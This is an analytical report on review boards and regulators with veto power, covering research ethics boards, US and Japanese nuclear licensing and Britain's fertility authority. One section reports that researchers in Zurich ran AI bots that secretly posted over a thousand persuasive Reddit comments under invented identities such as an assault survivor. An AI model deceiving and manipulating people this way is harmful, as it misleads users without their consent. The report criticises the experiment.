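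Defenders reply that the boards' main benefit is unseen, because researchers who expect a review may drop a dangerous plan or write a more honest consent form before submitting anything. Defenders also argue that a scientist who badly wants a result is the wrong person to judge how much risk a stranger should bear, and the Tuskegee study is evidence for this. The first argument is harder to assess because it would sound just as plausible if the boards prevented nothing.

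Known failures do not settle the matter either. Kutz described the death of a 47-year-old man in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas. The board had not made sure participants knew about the drug's serious side effects, and the lead researcher had repeatedly left a man with no US medical licence in charge of the trial. The case can be read as proof that boards are useless or that they need to be stricter. As in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, much of what went wrong happened after approval, when a board depends on what researchers report.

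A trial in premature babies led to a dispute over which risks parents must be told about. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites gave the babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range, to learn which would better prevent blindness. The lower level reduced eye disease, but more of the babies who received it died. Paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result, which probably saved lives. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections ruled that the consent form approved by the lead site's board had not told parents about the foreseeable risks, including death. The office then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and it had not finished by January 2023.

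GAO's evidence does not prove either side right, but the case for a veto is much better for trials of implants and experimental drugs than for interviews and surveys. In such trials a bad decision can kill, and two of the three boards in the undercover test rejected a plan that should never have reached a patient. Interviews and surveys usually carry less risk of harm, yet the delay is much the same. In one study of boards from 2017 and 2018, the average wait for a full review at a university was 44 days. The revised rules roughly follow this division, keeping the veto mainly for the riskier research.

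### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested, without telling users, whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told its members in April 2025.

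A university ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand and warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, as Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post*. The researchers did neither. A university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force and that the researchers were responsible for the project. Swiss law gives ethics committees binding authority over research on disease and the human body, but the law did not cover this study of online persuasion.

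The university initially stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). This was awkward because the researchers were free to disregard the advice in the committee's assessment, so they could say that an ethics committee had reviewed their work even if they had not followed its advice.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must know about a study's risks, even low ones, because taking part is a service to others. The argument for secrecy was that people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine. That is a serious scientific difficulty, but it does not explain why the bots needed to pose as survivors of sexual assault.

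A binding vote might not have prevented the experiment. If an American university had applied the Common Rule to the study, a board would have had to approve it, because the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments does not cover people who have not agreed to take part or to be deceived. But American boards can waive informed consent in some circumstances, and one might have done so here if it judged the risk to be minimal. With a binding vote, though, the researchers would have had to persuade the board and comply with any conditions it set.

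In Zurich, the consequences came after the experiment. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university's ethics committees promised a more rigorous review, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). A more rigorous review would not by itself oblige researchers to follow the committees' advice.

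## Nuclear safety committees and licensing boards

In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor near Detroit, known as Fermi 1. The AEC's safety committee doubted that anyone yet knew enough to run it safely. Like the Zurich researchers, the AEC went ahead despite a committee's warning that outsiders had not seen, and it let construction begin. Congress reacted by making the committee's reports public, and in 1962 it created separate boards that could refuse a licence.

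### The Fermi reactor and the 1957 law

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more fuel than it used. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) told the AEC in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) reports that AEC commissioner Thomas Murray told the congressional committee overseeing the agency about the warning, that the AEC offered to show Congress the report only in confidence, and that Congress declined. It also reports that the governor of Michigan asked for a copy and did not get one.

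In August 1956 the AEC voted three to one, with Murray against, to issue a "conditional" construction permit, which required the companies to settle the safety questions before they could operate the reactor. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, saying it could not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when it considered an operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the companies would have spent millions and the momentum would be on their side.

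The reactor did get its licence. In October 1962 the safety committee reviewed an application to run it at very low power (*Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)*, 1962). Some of the fuel melted on 5 October 1966, and in December 1969 the committee was still reviewing preparations for a restart (*Report on Enrico Fermi 1*, 1969). The accident makes the AEC's confidence look premature, but it does not quite vindicate the 1956 warning, which was about missing information rather than a particular failure.

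In 1957, Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent part of the licensing system, with up to 15 members serving four-year terms. The committee had to review every application for a commercial reactor, and its reports had to be public unless they contained classified information. The Atomic Energy Commission had argued that publication would make the members less candid. Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, worried that experts would refuse to serve if their reports might become controversial. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that members would change their findings because the public could read them.

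### Advice that the agency cannot skip

The ACRS still only advises, but it has a firmer position than the FDA's drug committees because the law requires the nuclear regulator to consult it on every new reactor. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, write a safety evaluation. The committee questions the staff and the applicant, mostly in public, and publishes a report. If it recommends changes, the staff must say what they will do or why they disagree, and the NRC's commissioners settle any dispute.

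Some of the changes were substantial. In 1959 the committee would not call a planned reactor at Piqua, Ohio, acceptably safe without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to provide one. In 1964 its concern that control rods might shoot out of a reactor at Connecticut Yankee led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. The committee held 40 meetings on a small reactor designed by NuScale, and in 2020 it concluded that the design was safe enough but listed several unresolved risks. NuScale changed the design to address those risks before applying for approval of a more powerful version in 2022.

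The committee reported that in fiscal 2023 the NRC fully accepted about 85% of its recommendations and partly accepted the rest. As with the FDA's committees, agreement alone does not prove influence. The design changes are better evidence of influence because a company has to pay for them.

Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews took only 3% to 11% of the time needed to license a new reactor. They put the average cost at $183,000 to $245,000 per report, excluding the time applicants and NRC staff spent preparing. Richard Meserve, one of Bowen's two co-authors, used to chair the NRC, so he is hardly neutral about its procedures, but the licensing dates behind the time estimate are public.

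### How a licensing board hears a case

The 1962 law created the Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, which work more like courts. Each has three members, typically a lawyer as chair and two technical experts. Unlike the ACRS, a board can refuse a licence, although the commissioners can overturn its decision. Its job is also much narrower, because in a contested case it decides only the points that an outsider has successfully put in dispute, while the NRC's staff judge the application as a whole.

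In March 2025 Long Mott Energy applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build four gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. In June the NRC invited requests for a hearing. An environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, filed four objections in August, and the NRC appointed a licensing board three days later. The board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) sets out what the group had to prove before it could argue that the reactors were unsafe.

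It first needed standing, which requires that someone face a specific injury that the licence could cause and a ruling could prevent. The NRC presumes that anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing, and a group can rely on a member's standing. Long Mott argued that 50 miles made little sense for its type of reactor. The board acknowledged the argument but said that the commissioners' earlier rulings required it to apply the presumption.

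The group then needed at least one admissible objection, which the NRC calls a contention. An objection must raise an issue that matters to the licensing decision, have support from facts or expert opinion, and identify a genuine dispute with the application, so a general fear of nuclear power is not enough. In January 2026 the board admitted part of one objection, which was that Long Mott had not shown it could pay to build and run the plant. It rejected the group's objections about the reactors' containment and environmental effects, and a later one based on confidential information. The group had already withdrawn another.

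Once a board admits an objection, the parties exchange documents and present evidence, and the board rules on the disputed point. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. If the board admits no objections, it holds no contested hearing, and the NRC's staff continue their review.

While the board was considering admissibility, Long Mott sent the NRC more information on fuel testing, spent fuel storage and flood risk. The NRC's staff had supported hearing parts of several objections, but changed their position on some of them after reading this information. The objectors lost the right to argue about the application, but they may have improved it by prompting the company to send more information. The company might have sent it anyway.

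### Three refusals, one of them final

Sources disagree about how often boards have refused a licence, partly because they count different things. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, fought the Calvert Cliffs 3 reactor in Maryland. Its release *Calvert Cliffs-3 Reactor License Denied* (PR Newswire, 2012) called the decision the second refusal of a reactor licence by a board, after Byron in Illinois. A release carried by Common Dreams (2013) called it the second refusal for any commercial nuclear facility, after a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The first count leaves out the Louisiana plant because it was not a reactor, and the second leaves out Byron, presumably because that refusal did not last.

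| Case | Board's reason for refusing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Byron reactor, Illinois, 1984 | Poor quality assurance during construction | Reversed on appeal |
| Enrichment plant, Louisiana, 1997 | Unfair effects on nearby Black communities | Partly reversed, then withdrawn |
| Calvert Cliffs 3 reactor, Maryland, 2012 | Foreign ownership | Upheld by the commissioners in 2013 |

In the Louisiana case, the NRC commissioners in 1998 rejected the board's demand for an inquiry into racial bias in choosing the site, but agreed that the effects on local residents needed more study. The company then gave up, so the NRC never made a final decision on the licence. Utility Dive's report that the NRC later reversed the refusal is therefore only partly right, as is the 2013 release's description of the case as a straightforward denial.

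Only the Calvert Cliffs refusal survived an appeal, and it concerned the applicant's ownership, not the reactor's design. The Atomic Energy Act barred foreign companies from owning or controlling a US reactor. The applicant, UniStar, had belonged entirely to the French state-controlled utility EDF since its American partner left in 2010. The board gave UniStar 60 days to find another partner before closing the case. The commissioners upheld the ruling in March 2013.

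The NRC rejects applications more often than these cases suggest, because its staff can also turn them down. In January 2022 they rejected Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information, though it could apply again. Still, no board in these three cases permanently stopped a reactor because it judged the design too dangerous.

### Fifty objections and no hearing

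The rules on admissibility explain part of this record. In 2017 the company Holtec applied to store used nuclear fuel underground in New Mexico, initially 8,680 tonnes. Six groups of petitioners, including the Sierra Club and oil and gas businesses, filed about 50 objections. In May 2019 a board found that three of the groups had standing but admitted none of the objections, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Board Rejects All Petitions for Hearings on Spent Fuel Storage License* (2019). The judges said the objections either were irrelevant to the application or did not raise a genuine dispute with it. No witness testified about the site, and the NRC licensed the store in 2023.

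An objector who fails at this stage can also lose the right to challenge the licence in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas and Fasken, an oil and gas company that had also opposed Holtec, could not challenge the licence for a similar store in Texas. Neither had become a party to the NRC's proceeding, and the law lets only parties sue over the result. Fasken had tried to become one, but the NRC refused.

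When the NRC denied a hearing on extending the licences of the two older Calvert Cliffs reactors, Peter Bradford, a commissioner from 1977 to 1982, called it "just astonishing" that objectors could be thrown out "with hardly a whisper", according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Plants Watching Calvert Cliffs License Bid*. A defender of the process, quoted in the same article, called such complaints "bogus".

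The law firm Orrick, by contrast, says in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that hearings have at times meant long disputes over issues with little effect on safety. Strict rules for admitting objections are a reasonable response, since hearings are expensive and some opponents would use them only to cause delay. But objectors have to satisfy those rules early, often with little money and no access to the company's engineers. If a board rejects 50 objections, all of them may have been bad, or some may have been good but made by people who could not afford expert evidence.

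The public can find it easier to address an advisory committee than a licensing board. RTO Insider's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (ASLB)* (2025) notes that when the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan wanted to restart it after a shutdown in 2022, a board ruled the arguments of anti-nuclear groups inadmissible. The ACRS, which has no veto, held a public meeting in September 2025 on cracks in the plant's steam generator tubes, and Michigan residents called in with concerns. The committee found the restart plan sound but advised the NRC's staff on how to deal with corrosion that might crack the tubes.

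### Capture, or problems fixed before a decision

Critics have long accused US nuclear regulators of serving the industry. The charge was easy to make against the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1961 congressional staff found that promotion often overshadowed regulation. Congress separated the two functions when it replaced the AEC, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But the NRC continued to grant approvals, and by July 2025 it had approved 89 applications to extend reactors' operating lives.

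The usual defence is that a weak project seldom reaches a formal refusal. The staff ask questions for years, the applicant changes the design or accepts conditions, and some companies withdraw. The changes at Piqua, Connecticut Yankee and NuScale support this account. Withdrawals are much weaker evidence, because companies also abandon reactors when they cannot find money or a partner. The ACRS also sometimes asks for little. It recommended a change in only one of the six early permits for reactor sites that the NRC has granted since 2000, where it wanted a clearer account of the danger from explosions on the Mississippi River.

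This defence works better for the staff and the ACRS than for the boards, because a regulator that has obtained costly design changes from applicants is not simply serving them. There is little evidence that the boards add much protection when they never hear the objections. Their main contribution may be to make staff and applicants prepare more carefully, since an opponent might expose a gap, but nobody has measured that effect.

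### Japan's refusal at Tsuruga

Japan's nuclear regulator has refused a reactor on safety grounds. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. That year Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and no minister can approve a reactor in the authority's place.

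The authority issued new safety rules in 2013 and required every existing reactor to meet them before restarting. One rule forbids important reactor buildings above an active fault, which generally means one that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. In 2015 the Japan Atomic Power Company applied to restart Tsuruga 2, on the country's west coast. The review stopped for long periods after the authority discovered that the company had rewritten parts of its geological records.

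In November 2024 the authority refused the restart, its first refusal under the new rules. The company had failed to rule out an active fault beneath the reactor, which was sufficient grounds under the rules, and the authority did not claim to have proved that there was one. It had already cleared 17 other reactors, so it was not opposed to nuclear power in general. The company said it would gather more evidence and apply again.

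Independence alone probably does not explain the difference from the United States. The authority had a specific rule to apply, and the reactor had been shut since 2011, so refusing permission did not reduce the country's current electricity supply. A US board usually considers new projects that have already had years of discussion with the NRC's staff. Japan had also just had a disaster that the public blamed partly on weak regulation, which made a lenient decision politically risky.

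### Deadlines and a smaller role for the safety committee

US policy has moved the other way since 2024, when Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act to speed up licensing. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order that set deadlines of 18 months or one year for certain NRC decisions. Missing a deadline does not automatically license a reactor, but the order gives the White House grounds to fault the agency for delay.

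The order also required the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum that the law requires and to confine the committee's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC soon let the Perry plant in Ohio and the Clinton plant in Illinois extend their licences without the committee review that its regulations required, and cited the order as the reason for both exemptions.

In November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the change general. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless there are significant objections. The committee will no longer automatically review licence extensions and will need the commissioners' approval to start its own broad studies, according to Gayed's investor newsletter, which welcomes deregulation (*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change "focuses that expertise where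 it matters most", and the committee's chairman also supported it (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

There is a decent case for part of this. Bowen and colleagues, who admire the committee, also think it need not review every extension, because the process is now familiar. Unlike the government, they want the ACRS to have the final say on which ones it still reviews, since the commissioners know less about reactor engineering and the staff may prefer that nobody checks their work. Gayed reports that, by the NRC's estimate, dropping the committee's review saves only 87.5 hours of work and $23,000 in travel per extension.

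The ACRS must still review applications for new reactors, because the 1957 requirement remains in the statute and only Congress can remove it. Several proposals before Congress would remove it and let the commissioners decide which applications the committee reviews.

### Hearings that start earlier

The NRC has changed its hearings as well. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the agency permits construction of a reactor, even if nobody objects. These mandatory hearings used to come near the end of the process, when the commissioners checked whether the staff's review was adequate. The NRC has now moved them towards the start and made their purpose public engagement and the exchange of information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). The campaign group TMIA objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*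 that the hearing now takes place before there is a review to check, that a member of staff can run it without any commissioners, and that it produces no binding result. An early meeting may well be more useful to local residents, who can raise concerns while the plans are still easy to change, but it cannot check a review that the staff have not yet done.

A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 is also meant to speed up contested cases, with most finished in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin soon after a board admits an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The standards for granting a licence stay the same. Applicants gain months, and a valid objection can reach the designers sooner.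 But objectors will have to argue their case without the staff's completed analysis, which is often the best independent evidence they have.

Another rule lets applicants rely on earlier approvals of the same design by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. After the May 2025 order, a member of the administration's staff reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" designs that the Energy Department had already licensed. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed to Congress that someone had said this. He said he had pushed back and that the agency would not do it.

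### Dismissing the commissioners

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had chaired the agency under President Biden, without giving a cause. Other commissioners later told Congress they were concerned that the White House might dismiss them too if it disliked their decisions. Until then presidents, including Trump in his first term, had respected the NRC's independence, according to Bowen and colleagues.

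A year later, the Supreme Court ruled on dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission in March 2025, telling her that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that she had no legal protection from dismissal, and it overruled the 1935 precedent on which such protections rested.

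The ruling did not mention the NRC, but its reasoning very probably applies to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated binding regulations and in-house rulings, both of which the NRC issues, as uses of executive power that the president must be able to control through dismissal. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection against dismissal without cause because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The NRC dates from 1975 and would struggle to claim a similar tradition.

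The commissioners hear appeals from the licensing boards, so the threat of dismissal could affect a refusal even if the president never speaks to a board. The threat could also affect the ACRS, because the commissioners appoint its members and will soon decide whether it can look into a problem that nobody has referred to it. The law already requires at least three commissioners to be present before the NRC can act, and Congress could also require more than a bare majority of their votes. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom an agency's leaders appoint, a group that probably includes the boards' judges.

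## Britain's licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses Britain's fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It has held this veto since 1991 and has survived two government plans to merge or close it. The law gives the health secretary only two grounds for removing a member, so he or she has much less freedom to dismiss a regulator than a US president now has.

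### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for the new field. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that the committee considered evidence from about 300 expert individuals and organisations, as well as 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or explained how it had used it.

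According to the government's summary in Hansard (1984), the committee's July 1984 report called for a new, independent statutory body with many lay members to license embryo research and control specialist fertility treatment. It also proposed that no researcher keep an embryo beyond the 14th day after fertilisation. At about that point, a line of cells called the primitive streak forms and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People who disagreed about an embryo's moral status could still accept a fixed limit, and an inspector could check whether a laboratory had kept to it.

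The threat of a ban soon gave scientists a strong reason to want licensing. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and it failed only after opponents used up the time available for it. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. According to the Court of Appeal in *R v. Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority ex parte Blood* (1997), the Act put Warnock's recommendations into law "with some variations".

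### Limits from Parliament, licences from committees

The Act's *Activities governed by the Act* prohibits creating an embryo outside the body without a licence, and generally requires a licence to keep or use one. Breaking these rules carries up to two years in prison. No licence can authorise some acts, including keeping an embryo past 14 days or placing one in an animal, and these carry up to ten years. Unlike NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, the law applies regardless of who funds the work.

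Within Parliament's limits, the HFEA divides the work among several bodies, as HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) sets out:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Outer limits and new kinds of treatment | Parliament |
| Policy and guidance for clinics | The full authority |
| Routine licences | A panel of HFEA staff |
| Complex or controversial licences | Licence Committee |
| Mitochondrial donation for a particular patient | Statutory Approvals Committee |
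| Appeals against licensing decisions | Appeals Committee, then the High Court on points of law |

A clinic needs a separate licence for each of its premises, and a research team needs one for each project. For example, Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied in September 2015 to edit the genes of human embryos in the laboratory, and the HFEA approved the project in February 2016. It could not have let Niakan put the embryos into a woman, because the Act prohibited that.

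The health secretary appoints all the authority's members, for up to three years at a time. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the Act on membership, bars doctors, embryologists and people who have commissioned or funded embryo research from serving as chair or deputy chair. People from these groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. The field's experts are therefore always represented but cannot outvote the other members of the full authority. Staff decide routine licences, so the lay majority does not apply to those decisions.

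The minister may remove a member who misses meetings for six months without permission or who is unable or unfit to serve. Members therefore have firmer protection than those of US health panels, but the minister can still decline to reappoint them when their terms end. The government also has some control over the HFEA's funding, which comes mainly from licence fees and charges for IVF treatment. It provides a small grant, and the HFEA must consult the health department and the Treasury on its fees.

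An applicant who loses can ask the HFEA to reconsider, and then appeal to the High Court on a point of law. Courts can also review the authority's decisions outside the licensing system. The National Archives' *IM & Anor v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* records that in 2013 and 2014 the authority refused three times to let a couple export their late daughter's frozen eggs to New York, where the mother hoped to carry a grandchild. It said the daughter had not given the necessary informed consent in writing. The parents lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Fertility regulator wrongfully denied consent for mother's surrogacy* (2016). In the Blood case of 1997, judges had similarly made the HFEA reconsider its decision about a widow who wanted to take her dead husband's sperm abroad. Both disputes were about law and consent,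 and neither required the judges to decide whether a treatment was safe.

### How mitochondrial donation became legal

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause blindness, heart failure or death in childhood, and about one child in 5,000 is born with such a disorder.

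British doctors perform mitochondrial donation by a method called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise one of the patient's eggs and one from a donor. Some hours later, before the eggs divide, they remove the two small packets of chromosomes from each egg and put the pair from the patient's egg into the donor's. The child gets its chromosomes from the intended parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor.

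Until 2015 it was a crime to put such an embryo into a woman. Parliament had amended the Act in 2008 to let ministers propose regulations allowing it, which both Houses would have to approve. Before asking for a vote, the government had the HFEA examine the science and public opinion. An expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but it wanted further experiments before any clinic offered it. The HFEA ran workshops, a survey and an open consultation in 2012, and told ministers the next year that the public broadly supported the treatment if it was well regulated. The health department then consulted on the draft regulations.

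The Commons approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015, and three weeks later the Lords defeated an attempt to block them by 280 to 48, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015). MPs spent only 90 minutes on the final debate, though by then the public argument had lasted several years. The regulations came into force that October. At that time no clinic in the world had offered the treatment, according to HFEA's *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015).

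After the vote, clinics still needed the HFEA's permission to start. The PET news service, run by the fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, reported that the HFEA accepted "cautious clinical use" in 2016, after a fourth scientific review, and gave the Newcastle Fertility Centre the first licence in 2017. The embryologist who performs the transfer also needs the authority's approval. Finally, the Statutory Approvals Committee must find that the patient's eggs are at particular risk of carrying faulty mitochondrial DNA, and that a child with the fault would face a significant risk of serious disease.

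### Thirty-five approvals and eight babies

The Newcastle team published its results in July 2025. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, described the patients and children, and Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, described the embryos. Together they show how many women reached each stage:

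| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Referred to the programme | 196 |
| Assessed at the advice clinic | 163 |
| Approved by the HFEA for mitochondrial donation | 32 |
| Had eggs collected | 25 |
| Had eggs injected with sperm | 22 |
| Had at least one transfer between eggs | 19 |
| Had a confirmed pregnancy | 8 |

Seven of the eight women had given birth, one of them to identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant. The HFEA reported 35 approvals by 1 July 2025. The doctors had collected eggs from 25 patients, though the HFEA described this in its statement as the number who had undergone pronuclear transfer.

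All eight babies were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable trace of the mother's faulty DNA. In the other three, it made up between 5% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood, which is probably too little to cause disease. One child later developed an abnormal heart rhythm and high blood fats, which responded to treatment. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the technique had contributed to either child's illness.

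These results are encouraging but come from very few children, and from the team that provides the treatment. One reason to keep monitoring the children is that in about a fifth of stem cell lines grown from such embryos, the small amount of the mother's mitochondrial DNA carried over with the chromosomes multiplied until it replaced the donor's. Hyslop and colleagues also cite a baby, conceived elsewhere with a related technique to treat infertility, in whom 40% to 60% of the mitochondrial DNA was the mother's. The Newcastle clinic must offer long-term follow-up as a condition of its licence, so the HFEA's control continues after it has approved a patient.

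The committee had approved every application it had decided, with four still pending when McFarland and colleagues wrote. The lack of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that it approved cases without scrutiny, because the clinic had already screened the women against narrow legal criteria. The clinic instead offered 36 of them embryo testing, in which doctors choose embryos with little faulty DNA. The committee may still have influenced which cases the clinic put forward. It is harder to show that its review of each patient added a further check, since there is no published case of it stopping a treatment that the doctors wanted.

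### The American ban

In the United States, a sentence in a spending law blocks the same treatment. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The law treats any such application as never received, so the usual 30-day countdown to a trial never starts. Approval by a research ethics board cannot replace the FDA's permission.

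In the United States, an FDA advisory committee discussed the technique in 2014. In February 2016 a National Academies panel that the FDA had asked for advice concluded that cautious trials could be ethical. It suggested starting with male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. By then Congress had already passed the ban, so no committee could weigh an actual application. Congress has repeated the ban in later spending laws.

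The US ban has the advantage that elected politicians are responsible for it, and many people think elected politicians should decide on changes that children will inherit. Britain's politicians also decided whether to allow mitochondrial donation, but they voted on it separately, after years of published advice, and left a regulator to assess clinics and patients. Members of Congress who want to allow it have to amend a large budget bill that they may need to pass quickly for other reasons.

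The ban also did not keep American doctors out of the field. In the first reported case, in 2016, a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, arranged for the embryo to be transferred into the mother in Mexico. The HFEA cannot control foreign clinics either, but British patients have a legal route to treatment at home, and the doctors who treat them must report what happens.

*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that an American board had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock. Under federal rules, the board had to review IVF research before the government could fund it. Officials let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it, so the government could not fund such research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Private clinics carried on because they did not need federal money.

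### Slowness, fees and unproven extras

Britain's caution has made patients wait. When the government introduced the 2015 regulations, Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, told the Science Media Centre that its progress had been "frustratingly slow". A woman who was 35 at the first scientific review was 41 when Newcastle got its licence, and IVF is less likely to work as women age. The Newcastle team had hoped to help 25 couples a year, according to the bioethics site BioEdge, but the HFEA approved only 35 patients in the first eight years.

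Parliament and the requests for further experiments caused much of the wait before 2017. After that, some women withdrew, some could not have IVF for medical reasons, and others were better served by embryo testing. The approvals committee may have added weeks or months to individual cases, but it did not turn these couples away. Researchers also gathered better evidence before 2017, including the Newcastle team's work on normally fertilised human eggs. Whether that evidence was worth the delay depends partly on how one weighs a known disease against an unknown risk to a child who cannot consent.

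The authority's reliance on fees raises a different concern, because more IVF means more income for the regulator. However, a British clinic has to pay the HFEA and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, whereas the sponsor of an American drug trial can choose among commercial review boards. The HFEA therefore has less incentive to please any one clinic than those boards have to please a sponsor. The fees may still make it reluctant to shrink the industry as a whole, but there is little direct evidence of this.

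Critics of the HFEA have a stronger case on paid extras. Many clinics sell tests, drugs or procedures, such as scratching the lining of the womb before treatment, with little evidence that they increase the chance of a baby. The HFEA rates the evidence for common extras and tells clinics to inform patients honestly, but it cannot set prices and has little power to stop a clinic selling an extra that is lawful but useless. Its defenders point out that patients can read the ratings and that consumer law bans misleading claims, though these protections are of limited help to someone who has already had several failed treatments and hears about the extra from a trusted doctor.

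The gap stems from the law's purpose. PET's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the HFEA exists primarily to protect the embryo, and quotes an official statement that presents the protection of patients as an additional benefit. The authority can therefore have strong powers over embryos but weak ones over what patients are charged.

### Two plans to abolish it, and a law still waiting

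The Department of Health's *Review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (December 2006) proposed merging the HFEA into a new Regulatory Authority for Tissue and Embryos. The government dropped the idea in 2007 after a parliamentary committee opposed it. In 2010 a new government, which wanted fewer public bodies, planned to split the HFEA's work between the general health care inspectorate and a research regulator. Supporters expected savings and less duplicated inspection. Opponents feared that abolishing the authority would lose specialist knowledge and public confidence. Ministers consulted in 2012, found little support, and in 2013 kept the HFEA but commissioned a review of its efficiency.

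Both plans would have kept some form of licensing, so they threatened the authority itself more than the veto. Ministers needed Parliament's agreement to move the HFEA's powers because these were set out in an Act, not in guidelines as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's were.

A detailed statute is also hard to update. In 2005 a committee of MPs judged the foundations of the 1990 Act sound but found that the law and the HFEA had not kept pace with technology and social attitudes, according to PET's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. Parliament revised the Act in 2008. In November 2023 the HFEA asked for another revision, with more flexibility over new techniques and a wider choice of penalties, including fines. It may now have to choose between a mild sanction and closing a clinic, which would also hurt the clinic's patients.

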